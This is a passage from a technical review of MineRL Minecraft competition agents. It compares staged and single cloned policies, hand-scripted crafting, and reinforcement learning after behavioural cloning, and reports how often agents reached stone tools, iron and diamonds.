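In this comparison, SEIHAI's fourth and fifth rates use the furnace. The fourth-stage gap between SEIHAI and Lin and colleagues' agent is too small to be meaningful, although they write that their agent clearly outperforms SEIHAI in every stage. SEIHAI's rate in that stage comes from 72 episodes and has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Both agents chose at random there, so similar results are to be expected.

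#### Filtering and voting

Most cloned agents stopped at the wooden pickaxe, but JueWu-MC, using cloning alone, made one in 96 per cent of the episodes in which it completed the first stage.

The first part removes variety from the recordings. For each recording, the program lists the actions that changed the situation, in order of first appearance. It finds the most common list and discards every recording that does not match it. If most players make the table before the sticks, for example, the recordings of people who made the sticks first are discarded. The sub-policy then no longer trains on examples of people doing different things with the same inventory. Such conflicting examples can lead an agent to waste wood when it is short. An agent with 12 planks that makes sticks, a crafting table and, by mistake, a second table has two planks left, one too few for the pickaxe.

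The second part trains ten networks on different random portions of the remaining recordings. During play, each network votes for an action and the agent takes the most popular one. If each network chose wrongly 20 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, five or more would be wrong at once only about 3 per cent of the time. The networks learn from similar recordings of the same stage, so their errors overlap and the benefit must be smaller. Voting helps most with mistakes that only a few networks make because of gaps in their data.

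#### Gathering materials

For chopping trees and finding ore, Lin and colleagues added a technique that directs the network to the part of the image each action affects. The program first learns to predict the next image's features from the current ones, separately for each action. It then learns a mask for each action, covering the features that make the outcome hard to predict. The policy receives the image features with those under the mask amplified. For the attack command, the learned mask covered the object in front of the agent, which is the block it is about to break.

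The sub-policy for iron ore also learned from its own successes. A second network learned to distinguish between situations in successful and failed practice attempts. The agent received a small bonus for entering a situation that this network confidently classed as successful, and a small penalty for entering one it classed as a failure. This kept the search closer to places that had led to ore before.

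#### How much each part contributed

Lin and colleagues removed the image technique, the filtering and voting, and the bonus for promising situations one at a time, and each removal lowered the score. Removing the bonus lowered it least, which makes sense because the bonus mainly affects the fifth stage, and many episodes end before that. The other two affect earlier stages that every later item depends on. No test removed the split itself, so these results show the value of the methods used within the stages, not the value of having stages.

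Multiplying JueWu-MC's conditional rates gives the share of all episodes that completed each stage: 92, 88, 85, 74, 34 and 4 per cent, with no diamonds. These rates imply a score of about 114, which fits the team's own training curve (it passed 100 after 2.5 million game steps) but not the official score of 76.97. SEIHAI's rates come from the official final, so the comparison between the two is biased in JueWu-MC's favour.

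Still, the gap in the first stage shows how much early improvements matter. If SEIHAI had obtained a log in 92 per cent of episodes and kept its success rates in the later stages, its score would have risen from 39.55 to about 57.

### Staged agents that lost to single policies

SEIHAI and JueWu-MC look like strong evidence for splitting the task, until one includes the staged agents that did badly.

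| Year | Staged entry | Where the team cut the task | Score | Best single cloned policy that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | CraftRL | At the crafting of tools | 23.81 | 42.41 |
| 2020 | HelloWorld (SEIHAI) | At quantities of logs and stone | 39.55 | 13.29 |
| 2020 | Rabbits | At rewards | 5.16 | 13.29 |
| 2020 | MajiManji | At rewards | 2.49 | 13.29 |
| 2021 | X3 (JueWu-MC) | At rewards that take long to earn | 76.97 | 22.97 |
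| 2021 | JBR_HSE | At equal intervals of time | 10.33 | 22.97 |

LAIR, another 2019 team that split the task into stages, scored 14.73, according to Milani and colleagues. UEFDRL scored higher, 17.90, with a single policy.

**Rabbits** divided the task into ten stages by reward and trained a separate network for each. A classifier identified the stage from the encoded inventory alone, much as JueWu-MC's scheduler did a year later. The team first trained each network with a form of cloning, then refined it with a variant of SQIL. Despite the similar design, the agent made a stone pickaxe in at most 8 per cent of its episodes. Guss and colleagues do not report where in the chain it stopped. The score may have been low because ten networks had to share the same data and game steps.

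**MajiManji** also derived its stages from the total reward so far. For each stage it used conservative Q-learning, a method that learns from recorded rewards and avoids overrating actions that the recordings do not contain. To handle rare actions, the team listed "necessary" ones, which players take only a few times but in most of their games. At each step the scheduler had a small chance of replacing the sub-policy's choice with a random action from this list.

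The idea is sensible, since most crafting commands fit that description, but a random attempt helps only if it comes at the right moment. If the scheduler did this in 1 per cent of steps and the list had five actions, the agent would have a 33 per cent chance of trying a particular one within ten seconds, and making a wooden pickaxe takes several in the right order. MajiManji scored 2.49, below the 2.94 of the organisers' own SQIL baseline, which had no stages. The 2.49 comes from the results table in Guss and colleagues' paper; their text gives MajiManji 5.16, but that is Rabbits' score.

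JBR_HSE cut every recording into equal lengths of time and trained a cloned sub-policy on each. A scheduler, trained by reinforcement learning, chose which sub-policy to run for the next few steps. This was meant to let imitation handle the detailed movements and leave only the larger decisions to reinforcement learning. Kanervisto and colleagues report that it did better than pure imitation but give no figure. They attribute the modest result to a trade-off, because longer intervals produced better sub-policies but left less training for the scheduler.

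Cutting by time also has a more basic weakness, which is that players progress at different speeds. Three minutes into the game, one may still be looking for trees while another is digging for iron. Each sub-policy then learns a mixture of stages, which defeats most of the purpose of the split.

**CraftRL** had the highest score of the staged agents that lost to a single policy. It learned to chop trees by reinforcement learning, and its team defined the digging and crafting sequences by hand. The agent averaged 50 points in the training environment and 70 in the validation environment, but only 23.81 in the final. The team does not explain the drop on its page. The final's unfamiliar textures may have hurt the chopping sub-policy, the only part of the agent that used the image as input.

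### The split and the methods inside it

Kanervisto, Scheller and colleagues (2021) came closest to a controlled test in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games*. They trained agents on the diamond task with deep Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, and averaged each result over five training runs. The plain agent scored 3.8. An agent with a separate sub-policy for each item, and rewards for every log or stone it still needed, scored 4.5. Replacing the learned crafting sub-policies with fixed sequences of actions raised the score to 33.5.

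The difference between 3.8 and 4.5 could be chance, because scores varied by about a point between runs. The split raised the best single episode from 35 to 99, but nearly all of the improvement in the average came from changing what happened inside the crafting stages while keeping the same division. These agents learned by trial and error, so the result may not apply exactly to cloning.

The same paper reports a possible drawback of splitting in a football game, where training one network to attack and another to defend worked no better than training a single network. It suggests that each network received fewer training updates because the two shared nothing. A cloned agent with a separate policy for each stage has a similar problem, since the image layers for chopping and for digging have to learn separately what the ground, trees and sky look like.

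SEIHAI and JueWu-MC show what can make up for that loss. Once a team knows which moments belong to crafting, it can remove the thousands of irrelevant frames around them and give the sub-policy only the few actions it needs. The split helps here mainly by making this short list possible. Random choice then becomes workable, because an agent that picks from three actions is almost certain to try a particular one within a second, while an agent that picks from 130 has only a 14 per cent chance.

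Mao and colleagues also argue for splitting on the grounds that a single policy could hardly learn so many skills without forgetting some of them. Forgetting is a danger when a network learns one skill after another, but it is less of a problem in cloning, where each batch can mix moments from the whole game. The single network that Amiranashvili and colleagues trained made a stone pickaxe in 82 per cent of episodes, compared with 31.5 per cent for SEIHAI and about 74 per cent for JueWu-MC by its own rates. This shows that an agent can make stone tools without splitting the task, but not that a single policy is better, because the network had the advantage of a readable inventory and hand-edited actions.

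For a builder with only recordings, a single policy that receives a stage signal, like WinOrGoHome's, is the easier first step. If the agent still gets stuck at one item, that stage can have its own sub-policy while the single policy plays the rest. Comparing the conditional success rate at that item before and after the change would measure the benefit directly. No MineRL team made this comparison for a cloned agent. The wooden pickaxe is a good place to start because a small network trained on inventories takes little compute to train and the recordings contain clear examples of every step.

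## Writing the crafting steps by hand

A small network can learn to predict the next crafting command from the inventory, but a programmer who knows the recipes can write the commands by hand. The rules allowed hand-written commands only in the 2021 intro track, though UEFDRL also tried them on its own agents after the 2019 competition. Its results are the most direct evidence of how much crafting contributed to the plateau.

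Crafting suits a script because the order is fixed and the inventory shows whether each step is possible. If the agent holds a log, it can make planks anywhere with a single command. In the organisers' report on the 2021 competition, Kanervisto and colleagues note that a crafting step can be programmed with one if-then statement. To chop a tree, however, the agent has to find one and walk to it using only the image. The image consists of 12,288 numbers that change whenever the agent moves, and it is hard to write a rule that distinguishes a trunk from a hillside in every light and at every distance. The organisers concluded that learning works better for this part. Digging is harder to script than crafting but easier than chopping trees, since an agent that digs straight down will usually reach stone but may never find iron.

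### From three logs to a stone pickaxe

The script below takes over once a learned policy has gathered wood. Its quantities follow the game's recipes. *SoMi-ToM* (2025), a test of social reasoning set in Minecraft, lists these recipes in full.

| Step | What the agent does | What it then holds | Check before going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chops trees (learned policy) | 3 logs | At least 3 logs; otherwise keep chopping |
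| 2 | Crafts planks three times | 12 planks | 12 planks |
| 3 | Crafts sticks once | 10 planks, 4 sticks | 4 sticks |
| 4 | Crafts a crafting table | 6 planks, 4 sticks, table | 1 table |
| 5 | Looks straight down, clears the ground, jumps and places the table underneath itself | 6 planks, 4 sticks | No table left in the inventory; otherwise move a few blocks and repeat |
| 6 | Tilts its view up slightly and crafts a wooden pickaxe | 3 planks, 2 sticks, wooden pickaxe | 1 wooden pickaxe |
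| 7 | Equips the pickaxe | The same | Pickaxe in hand, after waiting at least two steps |
| 8 | Digs down through the table and into stone | The same, plus the table and 3 cobblestone | 1 table and at least 3 cobblestone |
| 9 | Places the table as in step 5 and crafts a stone pickaxe | 3 planks, both pickaxes | 1 stone pickaxe |
| 10 | Equips the stone pickaxe | The same | Stone pickaxe in hand |

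Placing the table is the most awkward part because it needs a free spot within reach. The method in step 5 comes from AIcrowd's *Behavioural cloning baseline for the Intro track*, a starter program for the 2021 competition. According to MineRL's documentation, the agent can craft at a table only while the table is in view. According to a comment in AIcrowd's code, a bug also makes crafting fail when the agent looks straight down at the table, so the program first tilts the view up by one degree.

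If an agent stands on its table and digs down, it breaks the table and can pick it up again, so three logs are enough for both pickaxes. An agent that keeps digging until it has 11 pieces of cobblestone can also make a furnace at the same table, which earns another 32 points.

The script needs these checks because a failed command produces no error. For example, MineRL's equip command does nothing if the agent doesn't have the item. A script without a check would then mine stone by hand, which yields no cobblestone, and every later step would fail too. A script with checks can go back and get whatever is missing. *BAR* (2025) describes a Minecraft agent that plans backwards from its goal. In one example, the agent plans for two logs, makes sticks and a table, and fails to craft the pickaxe because it has only two planks left. It then fetches a third log and tries again.

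### How scripts fail

AIcrowd's baseline does none of these checks. Its cloned part trains in less than ten minutes on the tree-chopping recordings and chooses among seven actions: attack, walk forward, walk forward while jumping, and turn the camera in one of four directions. After 2,000 steps, a fixed list of about 800 actions takes over, which goes through the crafting steps up to the wooden pickaxe and then digs for 30 seconds.

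The baseline's average score was 8.6. Its script stops at cobblestone, and an episode that gets there has 35 points, so at most a quarter of episodes can have reached it. An agent that has only two logs when the script starts can't make the pickaxe, even though more than 12 minutes of game time remain. Letting it chop until it had three logs would avoid many of these failures.

Labonne (2022), in *Create a Bot to Find Diamonds in Minecraft*, extended the program to a stone pickaxe and gave the agent 3,000 steps to chop trees. Most runs still failed. The agent sometimes started in water, near lava or in an area without trees, and sometimes it fell and died. The script's fixed order can also waste wood. It uses 12 planks to make two batches of sticks and two tables before it makes the wooden pickaxe, so an agent with exactly three logs has no wood left for the pickaxe.

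A script can also fail if the agent is in water or under a low ceiling, because the jump in step 5 may not leave room to place the table. The table then stays in the inventory, and the agent can't craft either pickaxe. The script can detect this by checking the inventory, but the agent still has to find a better spot, which may require visual judgement that is hard to code by hand.

Changes to the game can break a script that used to work. According to MineRL's version list, MineRL 1.0.0, the version used for a 2022 competition, has no automatic crafting. In MineRL's documentation of the later controls, the agent opens an inventory screen instead, so a script that sends "craft planks" no longer works. In the 2019 final, the organisers deliberately made smaller changes, altering the effects of actions. Guss and colleagues report that the small hand-shaped sub-policies some teams had used were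 not robust to such changes.

### How much a script adds to a cloned agent

Kanervisto and colleagues tested the effect on the three UEFDRL agents from their shorter training runs, supplying the crafting actions by hand and leaving the networks unchanged. Over 200 games per agent, scores rose by 30, 37 and 92 per cent, all statistically significant gains. The agent that gained most reached 291 points, the total for obtaining an iron ingot, in three of its games.

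Only the crafting had changed, so the test proves that crafting was holding these agents back, but it doesn't show why the networks were bad at it. A script would help just as much whether the commands were too rare in the recordings or players tended to carry the table around before placing it.

The test also shows that crafting was far from the only obstacle. The team doesn't give the scores behind the percentages, but it reports averages of 9.5 and 13.1 at different points in training. If the agents started in that range, they finished between 12 and 25. An agent that averages 25 could have made a stone pickaxe in at most 38 per cent of its episodes. In the rest, it must have failed at something the script did not do, such as gathering enough wood. The human recordings average about 1,004 points, so the script closed only about 1 per cent of the gap. That figure understates the gain, because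 most of the human score comes from iron pickaxes and diamonds.

The largest of the three gains also depended partly on a few good games. The three games that reached a score of 291 add 4.4 points to the average, which is between a third and a half of that agent's gain if its starting score was in the same range.

A script helped reinforcement learners much more. In the experiments by Kanervisto and colleagues, fixed crafting sequences raised the average score from 4.5 to 33.5. The best of the five training runs averaged 41.4, and one episode reached 547, the total score for getting as far as an iron pickaxe. The gain was probably larger because these agents had hardly learned to craft, whereas UEFDRL's could already sometimes make a wooden pickaxe.

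Once crafting is reliable, the agent tends to stop at iron instead. In *Forgetful Experience Replay in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, Skrynnik, Staroverov and colleagues (2020) built the crafting commands for each stage into that stage. In 1,000 episodes, their best agent made a crafting table in 790, a wooden pickaxe in 789 and a stone pickaxe in 751, but it found iron ore in only 231, made an iron pickaxe in 83 and obtained one diamond. This agent had also practised in the game without the competition's limits, so the built-in commands don't fully explain its results. Still, it went from table to wooden pickaxe almost 100 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for UEFDRL's final agent.

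### The intro track of 2021

The intro track showed what teams could do when they were free to use everything they knew about the game. AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2021 MineRL competition* invited them to get the diamond "by any means necessary". Sixteen teams beat the organisers' baseline, and six of the top eight also appear among the top ten in the first round of the research track:

| Team | Intro track | Research track, first round |
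|---|---|---|
| WinOrGoHome | 645.55 | 10.55 |
| X3 | 442.38 | 68.12 |
| zhongguodui | 349.97 | 11.08 |
| MCAgent | 323.82 | 17.70 |
| xianyu | 79.06 | 16.71 |
| PA-P | 69.50 | 54.94 |

Every team scored higher in the intro track, by factors ranging from 1.3 for PA-P to 61 for WinOrGoHome. The freedom to write scripts is only one possible reason, since intro-track teams also had a readable inventory and unlimited training.

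**X3**, which placed second, used a behaviour tree for everything except chopping trees. A behaviour tree is a set of hand-written rules that checks conditions in order and picks the next action. For chopping, the team used SQIL, as in its research-track agent. The team also combined simple actions into longer ones, such as attacking until the inventory changes or a time limit runs out, and resetting the agent's view. To recognise certain blocks and avoid dying, the agent looked for particular colours in the image, a method that could have failed on the unfamiliar textures of the 2019 final.

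According to the published rates, X3's agent made an iron pickaxe in 70 per cent of runs and obtained a diamond in 10 per cent. Those rates would give an average of at least 485 points, more than the official 442.38, so the team must have rounded the rates up or measured them in other runs. The agent still did far better than any cloned agent in the competitions, and only its tree-chopping was learned.

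**WinOrGoHome** won with a different approach. It trained a single network by reinforcement learning, with neither human recordings to copy nor separate stages. The team's knowledge of Minecraft went into the way it set up the problem:

- The team reduced the controls to 20 useful actions and blocked some of them at times when its knowledge of the game suggested they were no use.
- The network received the last four images it had sampled, the current inventory and a running count of everything the agent had collected in the episode.
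- Extra rewards guided the agent through the items that depend on one another.

The agent used every fourth frame, so its 625 million training frames covered 2.5 billion frames of play. That is about four years of game time and over 300 times the research track's budget. MineRL runs at no more than 300 steps a second, so a single copy of the game would have needed at least 96 days to generate that much play. After this training, the agent averaged more than 560 points, and the team's best submission scored 645.55.

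That submission found 21 diamonds in 100 episodes. The diamonds account for 215 of its points, and the remaining 430 could cover an iron pickaxe in at most 78 episodes. So at least 27 per cent of the episodes with an iron pickaxe ended with a diamond, compared with about 14 per cent for X3, based on that team's own rates.

The intro track doesn't isolate the effect of scripting, because the winner was neither cloned nor scripted step by step. X3's agent comes closer, but nobody entered a version that learned to craft and had the same inventory and training. UEFDRL's smaller test is better evidence about cloning because it changed only one thing.

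### The dispute over hand-written knowledge

The organisers had good reasons to ban scripts in the research track. Guss and colleagues argue that winning entries in such competitions usually exploit the structure of one game, and that a contest held over several years rewards teams for accumulating knowledge of that game. Scores can then rise every year without any improvement in learning methods. A Minecraft recipe is also of little use elsewhere, but a method that learns to craft from recordings might learn other long sequences too. Guss and colleagues make an exception for robotics and self-driving cars, where they consider solving the task more valuable than any resulting algorithm.

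The ban was also hard to enforce, because deciding whether a piece of code contains knowledge of Minecraft takes judgement. Milani and colleagues write that the ban led to many questions from participants in 2019, often the same ones on different channels.

In their report on the 2021 competition, Kanervisto and the other organisers also argue that allowing hand-written behaviour gives a fuller picture of which approaches work and a fairer comparison between programmed and learned agents. They cite a contest in another game, NetHack, in which programmed agents beat learned ones by a wide margin. They still consider the high-scoring entries in the easier intro track less interesting academically, and advise other organisers to keep a harder track alongside an easy one.

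Scripts can also help the search for general methods. In their work on reinforcement learning tricks, Kanervisto and colleagues argue that a successful trick reveals something about the structure of the task and how a more general method might solve it. If scripting the crafting steps doubles an agent's score, its builder knows that crafting needs a better learning method. If the score barely changes, the problem is elsewhere and the builder doesn't need to work on crafting.

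The organisers rightly object to scores that credit a learning method with what a programmer wrote, but scripts can still be used as a test. A developer can run the same network once with its own crafting and once with scripted crafting, then publish both scores. The difference would show how many points the network loses by crafting badly.

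## Improving a cloned agent by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning could in principle repair any step, while a script repairs only the steps its programmer thought of. As in DAgger, the agent encounters the situations its own mistakes lead to, but it learns from the game's rewards instead of an expert's answers. Training favours actions that lead to items, whether or not human players took them often.

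Skrynnik and colleagues, who built the 2019 winner, describe how an agent chopping trees can dig itself into a hole by attacking a stump. The recordings contain no examples of a player climbing back out. The team mapped which parts of the image most influenced its networks. In one image, a network trained only on recordings responded to the stump, while one also trained by reinforcement learning did not.

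### Why practice can make a clone worse

Practice is spread very unevenly over the item chain. If a cloned agent makes a stone pickaxe in 5 per cent of the 440 or so full-length games that the budget allows, only about 22 games contain any practice at looking for iron, while nearly all contain walking and chopping. In a single policy the same weights serve every stage, so thousands of updates from play in the forest also change what the network does beside a furnace. When a network loses an old skill while training on something else, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. It is a serious problem here because the late skills earn most of the points.

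Scheller and colleagues, whose team i4DS came third in 2019, measured the effect on their own agent. They cloned a single policy with an LSTM from the recordings, then trained it for 8 million steps with IMPALA, a reinforcement learning method in which several copies of the game supply experience to one learner. After this training, the agent completed early stages more often and late ones much less often. Its average score fell to 2.9, about what an agent would score by making planks every time and then stopping.

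Four additions reversed the decline. Each figure below comes from three training runs, with 100 test episodes per run.

| Training | Average score | Best run | Best episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 10.3 | 13.8 | 131 |
| Cloning, with the inventory fed to the crafting outputs | 16.2 | 20.2 | 163 |
| Plain reinforcement learning after cloning | 2.9 | 4.8 | 35 |
| With replay | 9.6 | 10.5 | 67 |
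| With replay and a separate value network | 15.7 | 20.0 | 99 |
| The same, ignoring worse-than-expected outcomes | 27.1 | 33.6 | 163 |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting instead | 37.5 | 41.8 | 163 |
| All four additions | 39.9 | 47.9 | 163 |

The agent in the second row was also trained only by cloning. The team fed the inventory directly into the parts of the network that choose crafting and smelting commands, since the inventory determines which commands can work. The gain looks large, but the runs varied by 4 to 5 points, so three runs of each version are too few to be sure of its size.

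### What each addition does

IMPALA trains two functions. One is the policy, and the other, often called the critic, estimates the value $V(s_t)$, the reward the agent can expect from situation $s_t$ onwards. The difference between outcome and expectation is the advantage,

$$A_t = r_t + \gamma v_{t+1} - V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ and $\gamma$ are the reward and discount as before and $v_{t+1}$ is an estimate of the later rewards, based on what the agent went on to collect. If the advantage is positive, training makes the action more likely. If it is negative, training makes it less likely.

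**Replay** means storing past play and training on it again. The team tried between 1 and 31 stored samples for every fresh one, and 15 worked best. Replay lets the agent learn more from each game step and adds variety to the training data, which was limited because the competition's hardware could run only five games at once and their frames resembled one another. The policy has changed since the agent played the stored games, so IMPALA gives less weight to old actions that the current policy would rarely take.

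**A separate value network** keeps the critic's errors out of the policy. The clone had never learned to estimate values, so the critic had to be trained from scratch. If the critic and policy share layers, updates for the critic also change the features the policy depends on. The team gave each its own network and trained only the critic for the first 500,000 frames. With this change and replay, the agent scored 15.7 after 8 million steps of practice, which only brought it back to about its score after cloning.

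The team ignores worse-than-expected outcomes by replacing $A_t$ with $\max(A_t, 0)$, which it calls **advantage clipping**. A cloned agent's scores vary widely from game to game, which makes values hard to estimate. Suppose an agent at its crafting table makes a wooden pickaxe, worth 8 points, half the time, but the critic overestimates the value as 8. A success then has an advantage of 0, and a failure has an advantage of −8. Without clipping, training can only discourage what the agent did, including the steps it got right. With clipping, these outcomes don't change the agent's behavior until the critic's estimate improves. However, clipping also prevents the agent from learning directly from its failures.

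**The penalty for drifting** comes from a method called CLEAR. For each stored moment, the program keeps the action probabilities and the value estimate that the networks gave at the time. The loss grows as the current networks' outputs for that moment move away from the stored ones. An agent that smelted an ingot once and has not been near a furnace since is therefore still penalized for changing its behaviour there, as long as that moment remains in the store.

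The penalty was the more effective of the two safeguards against forgetting, with a score of 37.5 compared with 27.1 for clipping. Using both gave 39.9, but those runs had a standard deviation of 8.1, so the extra 2.4 points could easily be chance.

The last column of the table shows that the better clone's best episode reached 163 points, the total for getting as far as iron ore, and so did the best episode after practice with all four additions. Practice made the agent more reliable at stages it could already complete, but it didn't add an iron ingot. The comparison is rough, because an item obtained in fewer than 1 per cent of episodes could easily be missing from 300 of them. Still, the result fits the way the penalty works. In the team's description, the store holds the agent's own play and not the human recordings, so it can protect only skills the agent has used in practice, which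 excludes anything the clone had learned about smelting but never got to use.

According to Milani and colleagues, i4DS scored 40.80 in the official final, slightly less than the 42.41 of mc_rl, whose agent used no reinforcement learning. The gap is well within the noise of a 100-episode test. At best, reinforcement learning had made up for a weak clone, and a team could score as well by cloning better.

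### Sub-goals and a shrinking share of human data

CDS, which won that year with a score of 61.61, avoided much of the forgetting by giving each stage its own policy. Its method, ForgER, derives the stages from the recordings by listing items in the order they appear in a player's inventory and combining repeats into a quantity. One recording yields a chain that begins with 6 logs, 24 planks, a crafting table, 4 sticks and a wooden pickaxe. Six logs are enough for every wooden part on the way to the iron pickaxe, so an agent following the chain gathers wood that earns nothing under the game's own rewards. During practice, the agent earns an extra point for each item the current stage requires.

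Each stage also has its own store of experience, with human play and the agent's play kept apart. Training then has two phases. In the first, the policy learns from the recordings with a mixture of the margin loss and ordinary reward prediction. In the second, the agent plays, and training draws a growing share of its examples from the agent's own games:

$$f(k) = \min(1, k/d),$$

where $k$ is the number of the current episode and $d$ is the episode at which training stops using human data. With $d = 50$, the agent's own play supplies 20 per cent of the examples at episode 10 and all of them from episode 50 onwards.

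The agent forgets the human data deliberately, although forgetting was the danger for i4DS, because the recordings are partly wrong for this agent. Human players make mistakes, and converting their smooth camera movements into a short list of turns distorts what they did. The margin loss keeps pulling the policy towards the distorted action even after practice has shown that another works better. Skrynnik and colleagues tested this on tree chopping, where an agent that dropped the human data collected 62 logs and one trained by the standard method, which keeps using it, collected 49. In another test, dropping the human data helped when the agent had a crude list of 7 actions, but made little difference with a better list of 10. Translating the recordings carefully therefore removes much of the need to forget them. Dropping the data too early did not help, at least in a simple moon-landing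 game that the team also used.

Splitting the task leaves each policy with only a fraction of the recordings, so the first phase also uses moments from other stages, with the margin loss and the rewards switched off for them. The policy can then learn from these moments how the world works, such as how to get around an obstacle or float to the surface in water, without copying actions meant for another stage.

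How much practice contributed to the 2019 win is less clear than the method suggests. *Align-RUDDER* reviews the winning entry, CDS, and describes practice only for the log stage, where the agent chops trees. CDS relied on the recordings for all later items, so it learned mostly by imitation.

#### The ForgER diamond

The later paper announces that the agent mined a diamond. The figures behind this come from 1,000 test episodes for each of three agents.

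| Share of episodes with the item | 2019 agent, retrained | ForgER | ForgER++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 85.9% | 88.2% | 86.7% |
| Wooden pickaxe | 71.3% | 74.4% | 78.9% |
| Stone pickaxe | 64.2% | 69.8% | 75.1% |
| Iron ore | 9.6% | 10.9% | 23.1% |
| Iron ingot | 1.9% | 4.8% | 9.8% |
| Iron pickaxe | 1.2% | 4.3% | 8.3% |
| Diamond | None | None | 0.1% |
| Average score (points) | 57.7 | 74.1 | 104.3 |

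Only ForgER++ found a diamond, and it found just one. It used a chain of sub-goals that the team had adjusted by hand, which accounts for 30 of the 47 points between the first column and the last. None of the three agents had a limit on training time or game steps. The team also ran ForgER++ for 1,500 episodes, and *Align-RUDDER* gives its success rate as 0.0667 per cent, which is one diamond in 1,500. The true rate is hard to estimate from a single success, since one in 1,000 episodes is compatible with anything from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180.

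### Other agents that found diamonds

*Align-RUDDER* set itself a harder problem, since its agent earned a reward only for the diamond. The team found the intermediate goals by borrowing a technique from biology. Biologists line up the protein sequences of related species to find the parts that all of them share. The team turned each recording into a sequence of events, such as gaining a log or a plank, and lined up the ten shortest recordings that ended with a diamond. Events that occur in most of them form a common strategy. While the agent plays, the program compares its events so far with this strategy and computes a matching score $S$. The reward for a step is proportional to the increase in that score,

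$$R_{t+1} = C\,\bigl(S(\tau_t) - S(\tau_{t-1})\bigr),$$

where $\tau_t$ is the agent's sequence of events up to step $t$ and $C$ is a constant. The agent thus earns something as soon as it does what successful players did next.

The method produced 31 sub-tasks, each with its own sub-policy, and the complete agent obtained a diamond in 0.1 per cent of games. That requires an average success rate of 80 per cent per sub-task. At 50 per cent, the agent would find a diamond about once in 2 billion games. Success was lower in the later sub-tasks, which had fewer recordings to learn from and were reached in fewer practice games. The final training run kept to the 8-million-step limit and would have fitted the competition's four days on one graphics processor. However, development took about six months on 24 to 32 graphics processors, and a limit on the final run doesn't cover what a team learns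 from earlier runs.

DreamerV3, described in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), used no human data. It has three parts that learn together: a world model that predicts what the agent will see and what reward it will get, a critic, and a policy. The policy practices on sequences of about 15 steps predicted by the world model, which reduces the number of steps needed in the real game. Within 100 million game steps, all ten training runs found at least one diamond. At 20 steps a second, that is 58 days of play, although the team puts it at about 100.

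"Every run found a diamond" is a much weaker claim than it sounds. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, puts the rate at the end of training at 0.4 per cent of episodes, or one in 250. The team had also changed the game in several ways:

- Episodes lasted 30 minutes, twice the competition's limit.
- Blocks broke faster. An agent that draws its actions at random and picks "attack" 99 per cent of the time will hold it for 100 steps in a row only 37 per cent of the time, so slow blocks are very hard for it to break.
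- Each jump command held the key down for a fifth of a second.
- The agent received its health, the counts of over 400 items and the largest number of each item it had held so far, which told it which stages it had completed.
- Every new item earned one point, so a diamond was worth no more than a log.

The crafting commands remained those of MineRL. Another change fixed a fault in the original game, which ended the episode as soon as the agent broke diamond ore, sometimes before the diamond had reached its inventory. Some earlier agents may therefore have mined a diamond and received nothing for it.

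Its successor, Dreamer 4, comes closest to a direct test of practice after cloning. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a world model on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, cloned a policy from the same recordings, and then let the policy practise inside the world model. The agent did not play the real game until the test. Two features address the forgetting that i4DS ran into. Practice starts from moments in the recordings, so the agent can begin at a furnace without first finding a tree. The loss also penalises departures from a frozen copy of the cloned policy, which cannot drift as the recent policy used for comparison in CLEAR can.

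Over 1,000 episodes, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90 per cent of the time, made an iron pickaxe 29 per cent of the time and found a diamond 0.7 per cent of the time. It did better than the same policy before reinforcement learning and got to each item sooner. Unlike i4DS, it improved most on the hardest items, where the clone was weakest. But it had an hour per episode, a network of 2 billion weights and a prepared list of prompts specifying which item to get next. However, it had to craft through the game's ordinary screens with mouse and keyboard, which is harder than sending a command.

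| Agent | Human recordings | Training steps in the game | Episode length | Episodes with a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForgER++ | Yes | No limit | 15 minutes | 0.1% |
| Align-RUDDER | Yes | Up to 8 million | 15 minutes | 0.1% |
| DreamerV3 | No | 100 million | 30 minutes | 0.4% |
| Dreamer 4 | Yes | None | 60 minutes | 0.7% |

These rates are too low, and the conditions too different, to rank the methods. Agents obtained diamonds more often only with far more experience. Two examples are WinOrGoHome's intro-track agent, which obtained 21 in 100 episodes after 2.5 billion frames, and the clone that OpenAI trained on internet video and then trained further by reinforcement learning.

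### Was the obstacle imitation or the budget?

The budget was clearly too small for an agent that learns from rewards alone. In 2019 the competitor karolisram used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, without human data and scored 7.87, which means the agent obtained at most 3.2 different items per episode on average. In the DreamerV3 experiments, PPO averaged 5.1 items after 100 million steps, about enough to reach the wooden pickaxe. IMPALA, the method that had ruined i4DS's clone, averaged 7.1 when it started from a randomly initialized network. Some of that improvement comes from the easier game, but an agent given enough attempts can evidently learn to make a wooden pickaxe without seeing a human do it.

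More game steps would not necessarily have rescued the cloned agents. When Skrynnik and colleagues retrained the 2019 winner without any limits, it scored 57.7, no better than its official 61.61. Amiranashvili and colleagues cloned a single network without using any game steps in training, and it made a stone pickaxe in 82 per cent of episodes, more often than ForgER++ did after unlimited practice. Cloned agents therefore stalled at wooden and stone tools more because of how teams cloned them than because of the step budget or imitation itself.

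From iron onwards, the budget again limits what the agent can learn, because reinforcement learning can't strengthen an action that is never rewarded during training. The retrained 2019 agent made an iron pickaxe in 12 of 1,000 episodes. At that rate, it could look for a diamond in only about five of 440 practice games. If it then succeeded as rarely as ForgER++, which found one diamond for 83 iron pickaxes, its chance of finding even one would be about 6 per cent.

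Starting practice late in the chain gets around this shortage. Align-RUDDER did so by replaying earlier actions and Dreamer 4 by starting from recorded moments, and both found diamonds within the competition's limit on game steps. A builder with a small budget should therefore train mainly at the stage where the clone fails, while keeping the agent close to a frozen copy of the clone. The builder should also compare conditional success rates before and after training, because the average score could rise even as the agent lost its rarest skills.

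## Cloning from far more human play

Amiranashvili and colleagues suspected that the MineRL dataset was too small for cloning. Since 2022 several groups have trained much larger networks on thousands of hours of play. Their best cloned agents get past stone tools and usually stop somewhere between iron ore and a diamond.

### Labelling online video

People post huge numbers of Minecraft videos, but a video doesn't record which keys the player pressed, so a network can't clone it directly. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, describe how OpenAI got round this:

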